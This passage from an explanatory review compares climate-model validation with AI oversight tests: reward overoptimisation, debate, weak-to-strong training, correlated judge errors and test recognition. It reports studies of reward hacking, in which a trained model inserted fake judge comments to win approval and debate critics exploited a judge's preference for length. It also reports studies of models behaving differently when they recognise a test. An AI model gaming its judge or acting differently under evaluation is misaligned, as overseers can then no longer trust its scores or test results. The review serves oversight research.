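Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

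The table shows best-of-n sampling with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a proxy score that rises by 1.25 for each unit of d.

| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Gold score if noise were the only problem | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

A developer who sees only the proxy score would keep going, although the chatbot gets worse after the second row.

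The fourth column assumes that the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise with a quarter of the gold score's variance. Optimisation then partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high, so the gold score rises by only 0.8 for each point of proxy score. But it still rises, so ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

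The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they later tried 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The gold model and the proxies all shared GPT-3's design. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the results may not carry over to human judges. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident wrong answers, optimisation will raise both scores and the test won't detect the harm. The gold model also replaces only the people who compare answers, so it can't reveal cases where those people prefer an answer that merely looks right.

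#### Later versions of the test

Some newer training methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. In that test, GPT-4 took the gold model's place and compared the answers.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from a different model family, which makes shared errors less likely than in the original test. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach.

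That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were proportional to that, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. The plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is very slow either way. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the gold model's preferences.

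Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gain from a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. A developer should therefore allow more optimisation only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. This advice is useful but hard to follow exactly, because nobody knows p for a real chatbot. The researchers themselves found each peak by looking at the gold scores.

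### Debate about a text the judge cannot read

Researchers have two AI systems debate before a less capable judge in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can attack it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Only the debaters could read the story. Two copies of the same model argued for three rounds, and software marked whether each quotation came from the story.

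The comparison method was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge receives | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% or more | 92.5% |

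The human figure for the full story comes from earlier research on a less strictly chosen set of questions, so it is probably too low.

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Letting the judges question the debaters did not help. When human judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

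Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues suggested a harder baseline, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. If the consultant were right on 75% of the questions, the same judge would score 75%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both versions. When the consultant chose its own answer, the judge model was as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices and accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

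They also tested how much the benefit of debate depends on the hidden text. Across nine tasks, debate always beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it helped little or not at all on mathematics, logic and science questions where everyone had the same information. Much of the benefit in the hidden-text test therefore probably comes from the quotations, which give the judge parts of the missing text. A supervisor who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help.

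#### Debates without a hidden text

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relied on a real difference in knowledge instead of hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert judges. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

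Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. This is encouraging, but not far above the 50% that guessing would give. When several judges voted and confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. The judges also did somewhat better on a related question that the debate had not covered, but this could easily be due to chance.

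Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, which left little room for debate to help. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which debate helped only if the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. Experimenters can measure this difference before running any debates.

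#### Training with debate

Most of these tests used finished models, but debate is mainly meant to provide a reward for training new ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a smaller model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

When the judge's verdict was the only reward, the result resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. The reward kept rising while accuracy improved and then fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

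In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and, in that role, earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

| | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smaller model, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Training with the judge alone | 72.6% |
| Training with debate | 74.7% |
| Training with the correct answers | 77.3% |

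Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the result of training with the judge alone. Burns and colleagues measure the gap from the weak supervisor's own score, and by that definition debate recovered 76% and training with the judge alone recovered 56%. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same starting point.

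The two-point difference in peak accuracy also matters less than the stability. The researchers used the correct answers to find both peaks. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop, and would benefit more from a method whose accuracy doesn't collapse later.

In early debate trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They add that mathematics may be a favourable case, since a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when no answer is objectively correct.

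### Training on easy problems and scoring on hard ones

People can often supervise a model reliably on easy problems even if they can't check the hard ones. An easy-to-hard test provides correct answers for only the easy problems, then measures how well the model does on the hard ones. Weak-to-strong training instead uses labels for problems of every difficulty, but some of those labels are wrong.

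Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained on solutions from levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as too hard for people to supervise. They trained one model to write solutions and another to evaluate them, on the assumption that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The first model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the evaluator's scores weighted their answers in a vote.

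Their larger solver, trained on easy solutions alone, solved 32.2% of the test problems in a single attempt, compared with 35.4% when trained on all difficulty levels. A plain majority vote among 256 attempts reached at most 46.0%. Voting weighted by the evaluator reached 52.5% with 1,024 attempts. Part of that gain may come from the extra attempts, but the evaluator also helped with the same number of attempts, especially on the hard problems.

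These totals include easy problems, which made up roughly 45% of the test. A score of 52.5% could mean 90% on the easy problems and 21% on the hard ones, or 60% and 46%. An easy-to-hard test should therefore include a separate score for the hard problems.

Sun and colleagues decided against using a measure like the performance gap recovered. Some of their models did better after training on easy problems alone than other models did after training on everything, so training on everything did not set a true ceiling, and the ratio could exceed 100%. Their "human" solutions also came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which were stronger than the models being trained. The models had also already been trained on a lot of mathematics, which may have included hard problems of the same kind.

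By 2026 the test needed harder problems. Kenton and colleagues note that another team's mid-sized open model could solve most of this problem set before any debate training.

Recent studies disagree about how much training on easy examples helps with hard ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them, and found that training on only easy or only hard questions did not bring consistent gains across all difficulties. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more positive results from training models on short procedures, such as three-step plans, and testing them on longer ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning on example solutions improved performance on the hard cases,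 and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. Accuracy still fell as the procedures became longer.

The two results are compatible, since a method can improve performance on hard cases without helping consistently everywhere. The studies also define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues' ranking avoids human opinion, which makes it better for studying how models learn. But an oversight test should divide problems by whether the supervisors can check them, because a long calculation may be easy for a model and far too hard for an unaided person.

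### When experts can only rule answers out

In all four designs, the experimenter knows the right answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* addresses questions whose answers nobody knows. It proposes asking specialists which options are wrong and estimating the model's accuracy from these partial answers.

Suppose each question has K options, and q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the option that a specialist has ruled out. The estimated accuracy is

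A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* assigns one specialist to each option and sends every question to a specialist picked at random, so that the choice of the ruled-out option stays random. The specialist only has to say whether their option is correct, which either rules it out or gives the full answer.

With four options, 400 questions would produce about 100 full answers and 300 ruled-out options. At an accuracy of 70%, the 300 ruled-out options give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 78 full answers. If the experimenter weights the two estimates by their precision, the 400 questions together are worth about 178 full answers, enough to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Each ruled-out option gives less information as the number of options rises. With ten options, one full answer is worth more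 than twelve ruled-out options.

The method is also sensitive to mistakes by the specialists. Suppose one in twenty of the options they rule out is correct. A model that is 70% accurate will usually pick the correct option even when it has been ruled out, and the formula counts this as evidence of an error. With four options, the estimate from the ruled-out options drops to 61%. The same rate of mistakes in full answers would lower the estimate only to 67%. Before relying on the method, an experimenter should therefore have several specialists in the same field judge some of the same options.

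## How the climate tests and the AI tests differ and what each can borrow

Researchers in both fields hide a known answer and score a method against it, but they hide different things, and their tests differ from the real case in different ways.

| | Leave-one-model-out | Sandwiching | Weak-to-strong training | Gold reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in truth | One climate model's run | Experts' grades or an answer key | An answer key | A large reward model's scores |
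| What stays hidden | The run's future | The experts' knowledge | The true labels | The gold scores, apart from a sample of comparisons |
| What the experimenter scores | The projection's error and range | The non-experts' final answers | The share of the performance gap recovered | The gold score after optimisation |
| Remaining gap to the real case | The Earth may differ from every model | The real task may have no expert who can grade it | People may make different mistakes from a small model | People may judge differently from the gold model |

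Sandwiching experiments often use real answers, such as doctors' grades of medical advice or the existing key to a law exam. But because somebody can already check these tasks, they are easier than the ones people worry about most, and the results may not hold on harder tasks. In a leave-one-model-out test, the method predicts exactly what a planner wants to know, such as summer warming in central Europe by mid-century. However, the prediction is compared with a model's output, so the result may not apply to the real Earth.

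Like the climate tests, the gold reward test treats a model's output as the truth, but people can judge the answers themselves. Researchers could ask people to rate a sample of the optimised answers to see whether the gold score is misleading, whereas climate scientists can't yet check a simulation of 2090 against the real climate. One advantage of the climate tests is that the run used as the truth is correct by definition, while answer keys and experts' grades can contain errors.

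### Models that recognise a test

A climate model's output is the same whether or not a scientist later uses it as the truth, but AI systems can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts of both. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test transcript looked more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen real one 76–89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model may be able to recognize tests without acting on that ability.

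Some models do behave differently in tests, though not always in the direction one might expect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. If even the direction of the effect varies, researchers can't correct for test recognition by a fixed amount.

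More realistic tests may help. OpenAI took about 100,000 public conversations, had five recent models rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in the new replies with estimates from actual use. This resembles a weather hindcast more than a model-as-truth test, because the reference comes from real use. But a language model graded the replies, so the comparison can miss faults that the grader doesn't detect.

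AI systems can also learn whatever earns the judge's approval. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model only for the judge's approval, it learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. A climate researcher can overfit a weighting method, but climate models don't adjust their projections to earn a high weight. An oversight method therefore has to be tested on a model that has been trained against it, since a method that works before such training may fail afterward.

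### Whether the stand-in makes realistic mistakes

Abramowitz and colleagues want a stand-in truth to resemble the models about as much as real observations do. The same condition applies in weak-to-strong training, where a small model stands in for a human supervisor. This model should make the kinds of mistakes people make, and its mistakes should overlap with the student model's about as much as a person's would. Burns and colleagues warn that today's weak models may err differently from future human supervisors.

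The evidence is mixed on whether people and models make the same kinds of mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people and 18 models across 19 types of question and found that the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, which probably exaggerates the contrast. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and 46 open-weight models made similar mistakes on everyday reasoning questions. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found a similar mix of error types in people and models on puzzles, although order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models. A small model may therefore be a fair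 substitute for a person on some tasks but not others.

#### When supervisor and student err together

A student can't learn much from a supervisor that makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of a set of two-option questions, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities the models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

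Goel and colleagues repeated weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Differences in accuracy accounted for much of this, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after controlling for them.

They also found that the usual ceiling, the accuracy of students trained on true labels, is too low. The weak supervisors were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the untrained students. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, and training on true labels raised it by 11.2. But the supervisors had some knowledge that even the students trained on true labels lacked, and combining the two perfectly would have raised accuracy by 14.1 points over the untrained students. The students trained on the supervisors' labels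 recovered 46% of the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and the usual ceiling, but only 33% of the gap to the higher one.

#### Shared mistakes across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models.

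Work in 2026 extended this to newer models used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation, so the three judges provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in all, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

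When AI models share errors, voting and averaging help much less than one would hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The closest parallel to a climate ensemble is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which averaged numerical estimates. If the biases were independent, averaging 15 models should have shrunk the bias almost fourfold, but on three of the four sets of questions it hardly shrank. By contrast, averaging the CMIP3 models removed a good part of their error in present-day temperature.

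Correlated errors mean different things in the two fields. Even independent climate models can have correlated errors, because they are all compared with the same Earth, which lies away from the centre of their distribution. An exam question has a fixed answer, so this can't explain correlated errors among language models.

Mistakes in the answer key could be part of the explanation. Suppose 4% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, and the judges make independent mistakes on another 4% of questions. The judges will appear about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46, because their correct answers are marked wrong on the same questions. The same assumptions give a correlation of about 0.08 between one of these judges and a judge that is right 65% of the time, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues found between frontier judges and smaller open-weight ones. This doesn't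 prove that their key was wrong, but experts should recheck the questions that every good model misses. Mistakes in the key could also help explain why more accurate models look more alike, since these mistakes make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors.

If the figure of 0.07 is about right, it also matters for weak-to-strong tests. When a small supervisor's errors hardly overlap with the student's, the student has plenty of room to do better than its supervisor. A person's errors may overlap more, because large models learn from human writing, including popular misconceptions. If so, the test would be too encouraging. Researchers could check by having people and the small model label the same questions and comparing how much each one's errors overlap with the student's, much as climate scientists compare distances between models and observations.

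### What AI tests could adopt

#### More than one stand-in truth

Gao and colleagues used a single gold model, so their result may depend on which model they chose. Kim and colleagues show that this choice can matter, since using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those related to the model that supplied the key.

Suppose a model that is right on 80% of four-option questions supplies the answer key, and the model being graded is actually right on 70%. If their errors are independent, the graded model will score about 58%. If it misses every question the first model misses, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will score 82%. An experimenter could treat each of several models as the truth in turn, leaving out models related to it, and report how much the scores vary. As in climate science, this would not reveal an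 error common to all the models.

Rotation would also suit methods that combine several weak supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains a student to weight its supervisors' labels, and the student usually gives the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which is best. Climate researchers would want to know whether this still works when several supervisors are near-copies of a poor one.

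#### Worst cases

An average over many pairs of models can hide bad pairs. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. With simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, the average was about 9%, but individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company that uses only one pair needs to know how high the rate can go.

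Choosing models from different families is a common precaution. In this study it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but reduced the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate rose slightly. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim at the rate

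p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The experimenter asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and well-trained models may make mostly errors of this kind.

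#### Blind comparison between teams

Different groups test debate, critique and other oversight methods on different tasks with different baselines. Even a single result can look very different depending on where researchers start measuring the gap, as happened with debate training. A joint trial could follow the example of the European climate comparison. The organisers would write new questions, because models may have learned published ones in training. They would give every team the same model and the same amount of the judges' time, and keep the answers secret until every team had submitted its verdicts.

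#### Checks for overconfidence

The teams should also submit a probability with every verdict, so that the organisers can count how often verdicts marked "90% sure" are right. In the first sandwiching trial, a count like this showed that the group was overconfident, which a comparison of average accuracy would not have shown.

Several judges' votes on one question also shouldn't count as independent evidence. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis treated the votes as independent. Repeat runs of one climate model cause the same problem in a leave-one-out test.

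### What climate tests could adopt

AI researchers often vary the capability gap between the supervisor and the supervised system and look for a trend. Recchia and colleagues note that Engels and colleagues studied in 2025 how oversight changes with model capability. A reliable trend would let researchers extrapolate to systems more capable than any they can test today.

For each round of a leave-one-model-out test, climate researchers could plot the method's gain against how far the held-out model's past is from the rest of the ensemble. They could then read off the gain at the real observations' distance from the ensemble. O'Reilly and colleagues moved toward this by reporting high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity runs separately. A plot would use more of the information and show whether the result depends on a few extreme models.

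They could also vary the shared error by adding an artificial offset to every held-out future. In the earlier example with 20 models and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the 90% range contains the truth at least 66% of the time until the offset reaches about 0.6 °C. The test can't measure the real shared error, but a planner could ask climate scientists whether one that large is plausible.

Extrapolation needs care in both fields. If a method's gain is 20% at a distance of 1 and 10% at a distance of 2, a straight line gives no gain at 3, while a curve that halves with each step gives 5%. The direction of the trend can also differ between tasks, as it did between chess and language questions in the weak-to-strong experiments.

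The idea of a ceiling, the largest improvement possible, could also be useful. In the five-model example, weighting reduces the error for model D from 0.98 to 0.85 °C. No set of weights could bring the error below 0.20 °C, because even the hottest remaining model is that much cooler than D. The method therefore achieves only 16% of the possible improvement. A low percentage can mean that the past record contains little information about the future or that the method uses the record badly, so it's worth calculating before tuning the weights.

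### Newly settled problems as hidden answers

Sandwiching becomes difficult when no expert is clearly better than the model. Recently solved problems offer a way around this. AI systems have recently proved results that had been open for years, and proof-checking software has verified some of the proofs. A model whose training ended before these results were proved can't have memorised the answers.

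An experimenter could give such a model a newly settled problem, ask for an answer and an argument, and have non-experts judge them using the oversight method under test. Neither the model nor the judges would be allowed web access. The experimenter would then score the judges' verdicts against the proof. Watson-Parris and colleagues' plan to reserve climate observations from after 2014 uses the same idea.

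A stricter version would collect the judges' verdicts while the problems are still open and seal them until the problems are solved. The experimenter couldn't tune the method to the answers either, because nobody would know them. But some problems may stay open for decades.

The choice of problems can bias the result. Problems that current methods can settle may be easier to judge than those that remain open. If most of the chosen conjectures are true, a judge who always answers "true" will do well, so the set should include disproved ones. It should also include proofs that the checking software rejected, because they contain mistakes made by AI systems, which may be more realistic than errors planted by an experimenter.

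Small samples are another limitation. With 20 problems and a judge who is right on 80% of them, the standard error of the judge's accuracy is about nine percentage points. The experimenter could get more data by asking the judge about individual steps of each proof, but steps from the same proof aren't independent.

A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the original problem, and non-experts may find this as hard as judging the proof.

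Results that surprised most specialists would be especially useful test cases. A supervisor and a model that both learned from the earlier literature might share its wrong expectation, and the settled answer would reveal the error. But they don't stay useful for long, because the next generation of models will probably be trained on the answers.
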